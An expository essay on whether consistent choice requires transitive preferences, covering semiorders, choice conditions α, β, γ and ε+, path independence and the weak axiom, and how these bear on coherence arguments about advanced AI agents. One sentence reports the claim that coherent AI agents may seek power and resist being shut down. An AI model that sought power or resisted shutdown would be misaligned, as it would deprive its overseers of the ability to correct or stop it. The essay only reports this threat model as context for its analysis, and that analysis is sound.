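# Do consistent choices require transitive preferences? Choice axioms, semiorders and coherence arguments about AI agents

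## What do transitivity, consistent choice and coherence mean?

An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it also ranks x at least as high as z. An agent here is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. Many economists and philosophers consider transitivity a requirement of rationality, and it is an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Transitivity also matters in AI safety research because of coherence arguments, according to which a sufficiently advanced AI agent will act as if it maximised expected utility, since any other agent would be liable to give up things it values for nothing. An agent can maximise expected utility only if its preferences are transitive.

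Two older bodies of theory are relevant to that requirement. Social choice theory, which studies how many people's preferences combine into one decision, includes conditions on how an agent's choices from a small set of options should fit its choices from a larger one. Mathematical psychology contributes the semiorder, a type of strict preference. On a finite set of options, an agent with this type of preference prefers one option to another exactly when the first option's utility exceeds the second's by more than a fixed threshold.

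### Three cups of coffee

Suppose someone prefers sweeter coffee, cares only about taste, and can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not one. Cup a has three lumps, cup b has two and cup c has one. This person prefers a to c, but is indifferent between a and b and between b and c. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms of expected utility theory one by one, uses this case as an example of a violation of transitivity and credits it to a 1956 paper by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

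Decision theorists define strict preference and indifference in terms of weak preference. They write x R y when x is at least as preferred as y. Strict preference, written x P y, holds when x R y but not y R x. Indifference, written x I y, holds when both x R y and y R x.

Preferences are complete when, for every two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, meaning that it ranks that option at least as high. If the agent weakly prefers neither, it has a preferential gap between them. A gap is like indifference in that the agent has no strict preference, but an indifferent agent weakly prefers each option to the other. In the example, the drinker has complete preferences by stipulation, and so is indifferent between neighbouring cups rather than having a gap.

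The drinker has five weak preferences between different cups: a R b, b R a, b R c, c R b and a R c. The sixth possible one, c R a, is missing because the drinker strictly prefers a to c. Transitivity requires c R a, since c R b and b R a both hold. This is the only chain among the three cups that violates transitivity.

Transitivity of weak preference implies several narrower conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists separately. Each describes what should follow from two links of a given kind:

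- Strict–strict: if x P y and y P z, then x P z. The drinker satisfies this trivially. The only strict preference among the cups is a P c, so there is no chain of two.
- Indifferent–indifferent: if x I y and y I z, then x I z. The drinker violates this, since a I b and b I c, yet a P c.
- Strict–indifferent: if x P y and y I z, then x P z. From a P c and c I b it should follow that a P b, but the drinker is indifferent between a and b.
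- Indifferent–strict: if x I y and y P z, then x P z. From b I a and a P c it should follow that b P c, but the drinker is indifferent between b and c.

The last three failures are the same pattern of preferences described in three ways. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but strictly prefers A to C, it also violates both mixed conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a longer version that is harder to dismiss as inattention than the one with three cups. It has 1,000 cups of coffee, from one with no sugar to one with 999 grains, each holding one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a person who dislikes sugar might well be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups and yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. If indifference were transitive, this person would have to be indifferent between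 the first and last cups too. Someone who insists on transitivity must therefore hold that the person is not indifferent between the cups in at least one neighbouring pair, though tasting them could not show which pair it is.

### Weaker conditions than transitivity

The drinker's preferences satisfy only part of transitivity. Two weaker requirements are quasi-transitivity and acyclicity. Preferences are quasi-transitive when strict preference is transitive, even if indifference is not. They are acyclic when no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point.

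Transitivity is the strongest of the three notions, quasi-transitivity comes next and acyclicity is the weakest. Transitivity implies quasi-transitivity. Suppose that x P y and y P z. Transitivity gives x R z. If z R x also held, then z R x and x R y would give z R y, which contradicts y P z, so x P z. Quasi-transitivity implies acyclicity because nothing can be strictly preferred to itself, and if strict preference is transitive, a chain of strict preferences from x back to x would imply x P x.

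Neither implication runs the other way, as four patterns of preference over the same three cups make plain:

| Preferences over the cups | Transitive | Quasi-transitive | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| a P b, b P c, a P c | yes | yes | yes |
| a P c, a I b, b I c (the coffee drinker) | no | yes | yes |
| a P b, b P c, a I c | no | no | yes |
| a P c, c P b, b P a | no | no | no |

The first row describes someone who can taste every lump. The last describes a variant, also from Gustafsson, in which the drinker still can't taste small differences but wants to cut down on sugar, and so takes the less sweet cup whenever two cups taste alike. This turns each indifference into a strict preference and creates a cycle. The two drinkers who can't taste small differences are easy to confuse because both have intransitive preferences for much the same reason, but most of what decision theorists have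 written against intransitive preferences concerns the cycle in the last row.

### Menus and choice functions

Preferences are attitudes, and how an agent acts on them depends on which options are available. Choice theorists describe this using menus and choice functions. A menu is a finite, non-empty set of options from which the agent chooses. A choice function C assigns to each menu the non-empty set of options that the agent may choose from it.

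The usual rule for deriving choices from preferences, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, is that an agent may choose an option exactly when it strictly prefers nothing on the menu to that option. For the coffee drinker, the rule gives the following choices.

- C({a, b}) = {a, b}
- C({b, c}) = {b, c}
- C({a, c}) = {a}
- C({a, b, c}) = {a, b}

The drinker may take a or b from the full menu. Cup c is ruled out because the drinker prefers a to it, while b is allowed because the drinker prefers neither of the other cups to it. If the menu has only b and c, the drinker may take either, so adding a rules out c but not b. Whether these choices count as consistent depends on which conditions one places on choices across menus, chiefly the contraction condition α, the expansion condition γ and condition β.

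The same rule does not give the sugar-saving drinker a choice function. For every cup on the menu {a, b, c}, the drinker strictly prefers another, so the rule permits nothing. Acyclicity is enough to prevent this on a finite menu. If an agent starts with any option and keeps moving to one it strictly prefers, then without a cycle it never returns to an earlier option. The moves must therefore stop, and the agent may choose the option it has reached.

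We can also infer preferences from choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice and dropping the reference to mental states, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him that far. In the coffee example, we can recover the preferences if we know the choice function. Both cups are permissible from {a, b}, so a I b; both are permissible from {b, c}, so b I c; and only a is permissible from {a, c}, so a P c.

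However, an observer rarely sees a choice function, and a series of picks can look cyclic even when the preferences behind it are not. C({a, b}) = {a, b} means that either cup is allowed, and the drinker takes one, perhaps by tossing a coin or because it is nearer. Suppose the drinker happens to pick b from {a, b}, c from {b, c} and a from {a, c}. All three picks are permissible, but an observer who took each one for a strict preference would record b over a, c over b and a over c, which is the cycle of the sugar-saving drinker.

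Repeating the offers helps only in part. If the drinker sometimes picks a and sometimes b, the observer can rule out a stable strict preference with some confidence, but not a preferential gap. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) notes that any agent that has to choose something may choose arbitrarily, and that arbitrary choice does not show that the agent is indifferent.

### The coherence argument

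To maximise expected utility, an agent assigns a number, the utility, to each possible outcome. It then values each course of action by multiplying the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads to it and adding up the results, and it takes an action for which the sum is highest. Coherence arguments are meant to show that advanced AI agents will behave as if they did this, whatever goes on inside them. Thornley, who sets the reasoning out in order to attack it, puts it in three steps:

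1. There are coherence theorems, according to which an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its preferences are those of an expected-utility maximiser.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be coherent, in the sense that one can represent them as maximising expected utility.

One strategy dominates another when it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. People who give the argument usually go on from the third step to claim that such agents are dangerous, for instance because they are likely to seek power and resources or to resist attempts to shut them down.

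Circular preferences are the standard example of the first step. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. The agent will pay a tiny sum to exchange its apple for a quince, another to exchange the quince for a pear, and a third to exchange the pear for an apple. It ends with the same kind of fruit it started with, and less money. Decision theorists call such a series of offers a money pump, because it leads the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

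The second step is a prediction about optimisation. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, gives a typical defence of it. If humans can foresee a violation of coherence, and computing a better alternative takes little work, then a strong and general enough optimisation process should remove the violation. Human observers would then not expect to find any particular incoherence in the resulting agent, which is a weaker claim than that the agent has none.

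The theorem that people cite most naturally for the first step comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes and a cup of coffee for certain counts as a lottery with one outcome. Thornley states its four axioms as follows, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: X R Y or Y R X.
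- Transitivity: if X R Y and Y R Z, then X R Z.
- Independence: if X P Y, then for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the agent strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: if X P Y and Y P Z, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that the agent strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to qX + (1 − q)Z.

The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Under independence, a drinker who prefers a to c also prefers a coin toss between a and tea to one between c and tea. Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that no change in the odds could make up for them.

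According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

X R Y exactly when Σ pₓ(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ pᵧ(o)·u(o),

where the sums run over the possible outcomes o, and pₓ(o) and pᵧ(o) are the probabilities of o in X and in Y.

No such function exists for the coffee drinker, because equality between numbers is transitive and the drinker's indifference is not. Indifference between a and b requires u(a) = u(b), and indifference between b and c requires u(b) = u(c). Together these give u(a) = u(c), but the drinker strictly prefers a to c, which requires u(a) > u(c).

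However, as Thornley points out, the theorem makes no reference to dominated strategies. It connects a set of axioms with a form of representation, but does not show whether an agent that violates an axiom loses anything by it. The first step of the coherence argument needs the further claim that such an agent does lose something, and its defenders have to support that claim with money pumps or something like them.

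Transitivity matters to the argument because an agent without transitive preferences cannot be an expected-utility maximiser. If such an agent can still avoid dominated strategies, the argument's first step is false and its conclusion does not follow.

The fruit trader example does not settle the question, because the trader has cyclic preferences and the coffee drinker does not. Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump covers only cycles of strict preference, so it does not amount to a defence of transitivity. Someone who offers the drinker b for c, and then a for b, has no reason to expect payment for either trade, because the drinker is indifferent both times.

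## Which consistency conditions make preferences transitive?

The coffee drinker can choose either b or c when the menu has only those two. When a is added, b is still an acceptable choice but c is not. Most of choice theorists' consistency conditions allow this pattern, but condition β rules it out. β also distinguishes fully transitive preferences from those in which only strict preference is transitive.

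### Five conditions on choices

Suppose that the choice function C covers every finite menu that one can form from the options, and let A and B be any two of these menus. B ⊆ A means that every option in B is also in A. A ∩ B is the set of options that are in both menus, and A ∪ B is the set of options that are in at least one of them. An option is permissible from a menu if the agent may choose it. The conditions are:

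- Contraction consistency (α): if B ⊆ A, then C(A) ∩ B ⊆ C(B). An option that is permissible from a menu is still permissible from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Expansion consistency (γ): C(A) ∩ C(B) ⊆ C(A ∪ B). An option that is permissible from each of two menus is also permissible from their union.
- Condition β: if B ⊆ A, and x and y are both in C(B), then x is in C(A) exactly when y is. If two options are both permissible from a menu, then in any larger menu either both are permissible or neither is.
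- Condition β+: if B ⊆ A and C(A) ∩ B is not empty, then C(B) ⊆ C(A). If anything in the smaller menu is permissible from the larger one, then so is everything that is permissible from the smaller menu.
- Condition ε+: if C(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then C(B) ⊆ C(A). Taking away options that were not permissible never makes another option permissible.

*On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) classifies α as a contraction condition, because it concerns what happens to a permissible option when the menu shrinks. It classifies γ, β+ and ε+ as expansion conditions, which concern what happens when the menu grows.

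Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, give a simple violation of α. Someone offered apple pie or brownies chooses the pie, but switches to the brownies on learning that chocolate mousse is also available. This violates α because the brownies are chosen from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

This person's choices also help to distinguish β from β+. They satisfy β trivially, because β applies only when two desserts are permissible from the same menu, and each menu here has only one permissible dessert. They violate β+ because the pie is permissible from the smaller menu but not from the larger one, even though brownies, which are also on the smaller menu, are permissible from the larger.

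For an agent that satisfies α, however, β and β+ are equivalent. Since β+ always implies β, we only need to show that β implies β+. Suppose that some option y in B is permissible from the larger menu A. By α, y is also permissible from B. By β, every other option that is permissible from B is then permissible from A, as β+ requires.

β+ also implies both γ and ε+. For γ, suppose that x is permissible from A and from B. Something is permissible from A ∪ B, and it must belong to A or to B. Whichever menu it belongs to, β+ makes everything permissible from that menu permissible from the union, including x. For ε+, suppose that C(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A. Then C(A) ∩ B is just C(A), which is not empty, so β+ gives C(B) ⊆ C(A).

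### From choices to preferences

To connect these conditions with preferences, let x R y mean that x is permissible from {x, y}. This relation is complete because something is permissible from every pair. An agent's choices maximise the relation if they follow the Maximization Rule on every menu. Brandt and Dong collect three classic results about when this happens:

- Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that a choice function satisfies α and γ exactly when it maximises a complete and acyclic relation.
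- Thomas Schwartz proved in 1976 that a choice function satisfies α, γ and ε+ exactly when it maximises a complete and quasi-transitive relation.
- Work by Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Georges Bordes in 1976 established that a choice function satisfies α and β+ exactly when it maximises a complete and transitive relation. Given the equivalence above, α and β will do as well.

Sen's result has a short proof. If an agent strictly prefers nothing in A to x, it strictly prefers nothing in any subset of A to x, which gives α. If it strictly prefers nothing in A and nothing in B to x, it strictly prefers nothing in A ∪ B to x, which gives γ. For the other direction, take an agent that satisfies α and γ. By α, an option permissible from A is permissible from every pair containing it and another member of A, so the agent strictly prefers nothing in A to it. By γ, an option permissible from all those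 pairs is permissible from their union, which is A. The permissible options are therefore exactly the maximal ones. The relation must also be acyclic, since a cycle would leave a menu with no maximal option.

### How α excludes cycles

α excludes strict cycles without any help from γ, provided that something is permissible from every menu. Suppose that an agent's preferences were cyclic, with C({a, b}) = {a}, C({b, c}) = {b} and C({a, c}) = {c}. Consider what it could choose from {a, b, c}:

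- If a were permissible, α would make a permissible from {a, c}, but only c is.
- If b were permissible, α would make b permissible from {a, b}, but only a is.
- If c were permissible, α would make c permissible from {b, c}, but only b is.

So nothing is permissible from {a, b, c}, which contradicts the definition of a choice function. The same argument works for a longer cycle, using the menu of all the options in that cycle.

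The expansion conditions, even β+, cannot exclude cycles by themselves. Suppose a majority of a committee prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. The committee follows the majority on every pair and treats all three options as permissible from the full menu. Social choice theorists call this rule the top cycle. It satisfies β+, since whatever is permissible from a pair is also permissible from the full menu, even though the committee's pairwise preferences are cyclic. It violates α because b is permissible from {a, b, c} but not from {a, b}.

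One can still describe the committee as having transitive preferences if those preferences may change with the menu. On the full menu it is indifferent between all three options, and on each pair it has a strict preference. Christopher Tyson showed in a 2008 paper, and Brandt and Dong prove again, that a choice function satisfies β+ exactly when it maximises a family of transitive relations, one for each menu, in which any strict preference on a larger menu persists on the smaller ones. If the choice function also satisfies α, a single transitive relation can replace the family.

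### The coffee drinker violates only β

Excluding cycles leaves two of the intransitive patterns over the cups, the coffee drinker's and the one in which strict preference is itself intransitive. Maximising each gives the following permissible options:

| Menu | a P c, a I b, b I c (the coffee drinker) | a P b, b P c, a I c |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a, b | a |
| {b, c} | b, c | b |
| {a, c} | a | a, c |
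| {a, b, c} | a, b | a |

The coffee drinker satisfies α, because cups a and b are permissible from the full menu and each is also permissible from both pairs that contain it. The drinker also satisfies γ, because a and b are the only cups permissible from both of their pairs, and both are permissible from the full menu. Cup c is permissible from only one of its pairs, so γ does not require it to be permissible from the full menu.

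The choices satisfy ε+, because removing an impermissible cup never makes another cup permissible. The only impermissible cup in the full menu, and in {a, c}, is c. Removing it from the full menu leaves {a, b}, from which a and b are both still permissible, and removing it from {a, c} leaves only a, which was already permissible.

β fails on a single comparison. Cups b and c are both permissible from {b, c}, but only b is permissible from {a, b, c}. β+ fails on the same two menus.

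In the right-hand column, α and γ again hold, because a is the only cup permissible from the full menu and the only one permissible from both of its pairs. ε+ fails because removing b, which is not permissible from the full menu, makes c permissible. β fails because a and c are both permissible from {a, c}, but only a is permissible from the full menu.

In both patterns, c becomes permissible when an option is removed from the menu. The coffee drinker loses a, which they prefer to c, while the agent in the other pattern loses b, which it would not have chosen anyway. Someone can reasonably regard the coffee drinker's change as an ordinary result of having fewer good options and the other agent's as a mistake, but this doesn't settle whether a rational agent must satisfy either condition.

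A similar argument links ε+ to quasi-transitivity. Suppose that an agent satisfies α and ε+, and that x P y and y P z. Then y is not permissible from {x, y} and z is not permissible from {y, z}, so by α neither is permissible from {x, y, z}. Only x is permissible from that set. By ε+, removing the impermissible option y makes no new option permissible, so only x is permissible from {x, z}, and therefore x P z.

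Conversely, an agent that maximises quasi-transitive preferences satisfies ε+. If z is not permissible from A, the agent strictly prefers something in A to z. If that option isn't permissible either, the agent strictly prefers something else to it, and so on. This chain must reach a permissible option w, because the menu is finite and strict preference has no cycles. The agent strictly prefers w to z, by quasi-transitivity. Any menu that keeps all of A's permissible options keeps w, so z remains impermissible.

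Together, α and β+ imply full transitivity. Suppose an agent satisfies both, and that x R y and y R z. Something must be permissible from {x, y, z}. If z is, then by β+ so is y, because y is permissible from {y, z}. If y is, then by β+ so is x, because x is permissible from {x, y}. So x is permissible from {x, y, z} in every case. By α, x is then also permissible from {x, z}, which means that x R z.

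The coffee drinker's choices depart from this proof at one step. The drinker has c R b and b R a, and a is permissible from the full menu. Since b is permissible from {a, b}, β+ requires b to be permissible from the full menu too, and it is. Since c is permissible from {b, c}, β+ then requires c to be permissible from the full menu, but it is not.

Conversely, an agent that maximises complete and transitive preferences satisfies β+. Suppose that x is permissible from B, and that some y in B is permissible from a menu A that contains B. Then x R y, and y R z for every z in A. By transitivity, x R z for every z in A, so x is permissible from A.

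An agent can therefore satisfy α, γ and ε+ and still have intransitive indifference. This is true of any agent whose preferences form a semiorder with intransitive indifference, such as the drinker.

### The weak axiom of revealed preference

Economists usually encounter α and β combined in a single condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 for consumers choosing what to buy. Brandt and Harrenstein's version for choice functions requires that if B ⊆ A and C(A) ∩ B is not empty, then C(A) ∩ B = C(B).

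The equation C(B) = C(A) ∩ B in the weak axiom combines two conditions. α requires everything in C(A) ∩ B to be in C(B), and β+ requires everything in C(B) to be in C(A). The weak axiom is therefore equivalent to α and β+ together, and also to α and β together. It holds exactly when choices maximise complete and transitive preferences.

Border's lecture notes *Preference and Rational Choice* (2020) state the axiom in terms of what choices reveal. If x is permissible from some menu that contains y, then x must be permissible from every menu that contains x and from which y is permissible. The coffee drinker's choices violate this, because c is permissible from {b, c}, but from {a, b, c}, b is permissible and c is not.

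However, Samuelson wrote about a consumer who buys exactly one bundle of goods in each situation, and Border counts four ways to extend his idea to agents with several permissible options. Under one of these, if x is permissible and y is impermissible on some menu that contains both, then no other menu that contains both makes y permissible and x impermissible. The coffee drinker satisfies this version because only cup c is ever available and impermissible, and a violation would require two such cups. Someone who says that the drinker violates "the" weak axiom is therefore relying on the stronger reading, which is now the usual one. Under that reading, if two options are both permissible on a menu, that is evidence that they rank equally. The readings differ only if the agent sometimes has more than one permissible option.

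### Path independence

Part of the interest in weaker conditions came from social choice. In 1951 Arrow proved that no method of combining several people's preferences can satisfy a few modest-looking criteria if the collective choices must also maximise a transitive relation. Theorists then asked how much of transitivity a group needs. In 1973 the economist Charles Plott proposed path independence, which *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* describes as a means of weakening the usual condition of rationality. For all menus A and B, it requires that

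C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

Suppose a committee has too many candidates to consider at once. It divides them into two groups, finds the permissible candidates in each group, and then chooses from those. Path independence requires that, however the committee divides the candidates, the final result is the same as if it had considered them all together.

Mark Aizerman and Andrew Malishevski showed in 1981 that path independence is equivalent to α and ε+ together. To derive path independence from the two conditions, let D be C(A) ∪ C(B), the set of options permissible from A or from B. By α, any option permissible from A ∪ B is also permissible from whichever of the two menus contains it, so it is in D. ε+ then implies that every option permissible from D is permissible from A ∪ B, and α implies the converse. So C(D) = C(A ∪ B).

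In the other direction, suppose the agent splits a menu A into a smaller menu B and the remaining options. Path independence implies that an option in B can be permissible from A only if it is permissible from B, which is α. For ε+, suppose that B contains everything that is permissible from A. Applying path independence to A and B, whose union is A, gives C(A) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)). Applying it to C(A) and B, whose union is B, gives the same expression for C(B), because C(C(A)) = C(A). Hence C(A) = C(B), which is somewhat stronger than ε+. *A short way to stability* (2025) defines a path-independent choice function by this equality and α.

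The coffee drinker's choices are path independent. If the drinker first considers {a, c}, only a survives, and a and b are both permissible in the second round. If the drinker first considers {b, c}, both survive, and the second round is the full menu, from which a and b are permissible. Starting with {a, b} gives the same result. The division does matter when a P b, b P c and a I c. Comparing a with b first eliminates b, and then a and c are both permissible. Comparing b with c first eliminates c, and then only a is permissible.

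A path-independent agent thus has transitive strict preferences, by the proof from α and ε+ above, but its indifference may still be intransitive. Path independence requires that the order in which the agent considers options not affect what it may finally choose. It does not require b and c to remain equally permissible after an option better than c becomes available.

Path independence also permits choices that do not maximise any preference relation, because it does not imply γ. *Sequential choice functions and stability problems* (2024) considers an agent with a quota that always takes the best q options on a menu. Suppose a school with two places ranks three applicants. It admits both applicants from any pair and the top two from all three. The third-ranked applicant is admitted when only one rival applies but not when both do, so γ fails. But if the school first chooses within groups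 and then chooses among those it selected, it ends up with the same two applicants however they are grouped. Here C(A) is the set of applicants the school admits together, rather than a set from which it picks one.

*Stable and metastable contract networks* (2022) states another theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski: for any path-independent choice function that always permits something, there is a set of strict rankings such that an option is permissible exactly when at least one of them places it first among the options on the menu. The coffee drinker's choices require two rankings, one with a first, then c, then b, and the other with b first, then a, then c. From {b, c}, the first ranking selects c and the second selects b. From {a, c}, both select a, and from the full menu, the first selects a and the second selects b. These are exactly the drinker's permissible options. Two people with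 transitive preferences who agree only that a is better than c, and who allow each other's favourites, would therefore choose in the same way as one person who cannot taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes.

### Agents that always pick one option

If an agent always picks exactly one option, then α alone gives transitivity. Let x P y now mean that the agent picks x from {x, y}, and suppose that x P y and y P z. The agent cannot pick y from {x, y, z}, because by α it would then pick y from {x, y}. It cannot pick z either, because by α it would then pick z from {y, z}. So it picks x, and by α it also picks x from {x, z}, which means x P z. Since the agent picks one option from every pair, P is a transitive ranking without ties. By α again, the agent picks the highest-ranked option from any menu.

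The hierarchy leads to the same conclusion. An agent that always picks one option satisfies β automatically, because β applies only where two options are permissible. If the agent also satisfies α, its preferences are transitive.

This result concerns picks, and the preferences behind them can still be intransitive. If the coffee drinker always takes the sweeter of two cups that taste alike, the picks are a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, and a from both {a, c} and {a, b, c}. These picks satisfy α and reveal a ranking of a over b over c, although the drinker is indifferent between a and b and between b and c. An agent that has to pick can also violate α. If the drinker's picks from the three pairs form a cycle, no pick from {a, b, c} is consistent with α. The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the same pick from the same menu, so it doesn't cover someone who tosses a coin between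 equally good cups.

### The menus that the proofs require

Every proof of transitivity above uses a menu of three options. Border notes that the theorem on the weak axiom holds whenever every set of two or three options is a menu, leaving aside menus of one. With ten options there are 45 pairs and 120 triples, out of 1,023 possible menus.

Satisfying α does not guarantee transitive preferences when an agent chooses only from pairs. *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* (Cantone, Giarlotta and Watson, 2017) considers an agent that faces only pairs and picks x over y, y over z and z over x. The agent satisfies α despite this cycle, because α can compare choices from pairs only with choices from single options. The inconsistency appears only when one asks what the agent would choose from all three.

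Cantone and colleagues also work out when a partial record of choices can belong to an agent that satisfies α on every menu. First, the record itself must satisfy α. Second, for any group of observed menus, at least one option must be permissible in every menu of the group that contains it. The cyclic record fails the second condition because each of the three options loses once. By contrast, any partial record that satisfies β can belong to an agent that satisfies β on every menu.

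How much this matters depends on what the conditions are for. Border distinguishes economists who want to test whether observed purchases fit a theory from those who want criteria for good decisions. Shoppers choose from everything they can afford at given prices, never from just two or three options, so theorems that assume choices from every finite menu are of no use for testing purchases. Someone seeking criteria for good decisions, however, can ask how a group ought to choose from menus it may never face. Sen added that even conclusions from purchase data rest mostly on assumption. With only two goods there are infinitely many possible budgets, and an economist observes only a few of them. Sen therefore asked why one should assume consistency across unobserved budgets but not across other menus.

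In some settings, no menu can consist of just two options, and consistency then no longer excludes cycles. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt 2017) describes 100 delegates who must divide a national budget, starting from four proposals. They prefer proposal 1 to proposal 2 by 70 votes to 30, proposal 2 to proposal 3 by 55 to 45, and proposal 3 to proposal 1 by 55 to 45. But the delegates may also adopt any mixture of the proposals, so every menu that contains two proposals also contains all mixtures of the two. One mixture ranks above another if, when one proposal is drawn at random from each, a random delegate is more likely to prefer the first draw than the second. A mixture with a sixth of proposal 1, a sixth of proposal 2 and two thirds of proposal 3 is then at least as good as every alternative. Choosing the best mixtures from each such menu satisfies contraction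 and expansion consistency, even though the majority preferences among the original proposals are cyclic.

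## Must a rational agent satisfy the consistency conditions?

The theorems show what α and β imply, but not that a rational agent has to satisfy either condition. The two conditions need separate defences. α excludes cycles of strict preference, but only β excludes the coffee drinker's intransitive indifference, so an argument that supports only α is not an objection to the drinker.

### The case for α

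Suppose an agent may choose x from a large menu because nothing on that menu is better. Taking other options away can't make any of the remaining ones better than x, so the agent may still choose x. α therefore follows, provided that the agent chooses by comparing options with each other and that the result of a comparison doesn't depend on what else is available.

In a 1970 book, Amartya Sen explained the two conditions with an analogy to sport. Under α, if the world champion is Pakistani, that player must also be the champion of Pakistan. Under β, if one champion of Pakistan is a world champion, then all champions of Pakistan must be world champions. α is hard to deny, but β is much less obvious, since two players can draw with each other at home and get different results against foreign opponents.

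### The case for β

The best argument for β starts from the idea that two options are both permissible only if they are equally good. If b and c are equally good and a is better than c, then a must be better than b. Adding a to the menu should therefore exclude both b and c or neither.

Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, gives a related interpretation of what full transitivity adds. Whenever an agent prefers one option to another, it must be able to judge any third option worse than the preferred option or better than the other. Tyson considers this less immediately appealing than the requirement that strict preference be acyclic.

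The coffee drinker can't place cup b in this way. The drinker prefers a to c, but b tastes no worse than a and no better than c. By stipulation, the drinker cares only about taste. If the drinker cared about the amount of sugar itself, b would rank between the other two and the preferences would be transitive. Cups b and c are both permissible because the drinker notices no difference between them, but that doesn't make them equally good. Adding a gives the drinker a reason to reject c but not b, because only c tastes worse than a.

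A defender of β can reply that the drinker is ignoring evidence. Gustafsson points out, about his own sugar-saving drinker, that one can tell two cups apart indirectly by comparing each with a third. Cup c tastes different from a, and b does not. A drinker who knows about this noticeable difference between b and c seems to have some reason to take b even when a is unavailable.

This reply succeeds if the comparison with a is evidence that b is more enjoyable than c by an amount too small to notice in a single sip. The drinker then has a reason to prefer b, and β describes how a better-informed drinker would choose. But if enjoyment depends only on what the drinker can taste, the comparison shows only that b contains more sugar, which the drinker doesn't care about. The argument for β therefore needs an underlying quantity that the agent wants more of and can't measure precisely. Without one,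 the drinker's choices have a sensible explanation and β lacks its main support.

### When the menu itself matters

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, raises a more general objection that also applies to α. He argues that we can judge whether choices are consistent only by referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. In his examples, people violate α for ordinary reasons.

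In one example, a guest at dinner can take the last apple in the fruit basket or go without. The guest wants the apple but politely leaves it. Had there been two apples, the guest would have taken one. So an apple that is permissible to choose from the larger menu is impermissible to choose from the smaller one.

In another example, a visitor can either have tea at a distant acquaintance's home or go away, and chooses tea. If the acquaintance offers cocaine as well, the visitor goes away. The visitor doesn't want the cocaine, but learns something about the host from the offer. Going away is therefore permissible when there are three options but not when there are only two.

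A modest eater always takes the second-largest piece of cake. This person chooses the small piece when offered a small and a medium one, but chooses the medium piece when a large one is added.

These people also violate γ. The modest eater chooses the small piece over the medium one and over the large one, but not when all three are available. The guest would go without rather than take the last apple, whichever of the two it is, but takes one when both are there. The visitor would choose tea over going away, and presumably over cocaine, but refuses tea when the host also offers cocaine and going away is possible.

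Their choices from pairs are nevertheless transitive. The modest eater takes small over medium, medium over large, and small over large. An agent can therefore have transitive preferences over pairs and still violate α, because α restricts how choices from larger menus relate to choices from pairs.

The modest eater and the visitor satisfy β trivially, because they have only one permissible option on each menu, so their cases are not direct evidence against β. But Sen's general point applies to the coffee drinker, since whether b and c should be permissible together depends on why the drinker accepts both. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) answers yes.

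### How finely to describe the options

The usual reply to Sen is that his examples describe the options too coarsely. Brandt and Harrenstein suggest that each of the modest person's options is a piece of cake together with the pieces left for others. Taking the medium piece and leaving a small one is then a different option from taking it and leaving a small and a large one. No single option is permissible from one menu and impermissible from another, so the choices don't violate α. In the same way, taking the last apple differs from taking one of two, and tea with a respectable host differs from tea with a host who offers cocaine.

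However, one can describe any option in this way. If every description includes the menu from which the agent chooses, no option appears on two menus, so α, γ and β, which compare choices across menus, rule out no pattern of choices. Even the person who switches from apple pie to brownies on hearing about the chocolate mousse counts as consistent, because pie when mousse is on the menu and pie when it isn't are different options. Gustafsson makes the same point about acyclicity. Without limits on how to individuate outcomes, every sequence of choices is compatible with every requirement.

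He therefore proposes the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, under which two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. A guest may reasonably care whether anyone else gets an apple, so taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes. But if a diner has no reason to care whether mousse was also on the menu, getting the pie is the same outcome either way.

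Gustafsson tests the principle on a person who can stay at home, go to Rome or go mountaineering. This person prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to home when those are the only alternatives, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences are transitive if we distinguish staying at home as a coward from staying at home without being one. The person then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice. But suppose the person also prefers mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home when Rome was the only alternative. Staying at home is not cowardly in that case, so the principle treats the outcome as home without cowardice, and the preferences are cyclic.

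The principle preserves the consistency conditions, but to apply it, one must already know which differences a rational agent may care about, and the agent's choices don't show this. Tests of consistency therefore still need an external standard, as Sen said, and the principle supplies one.

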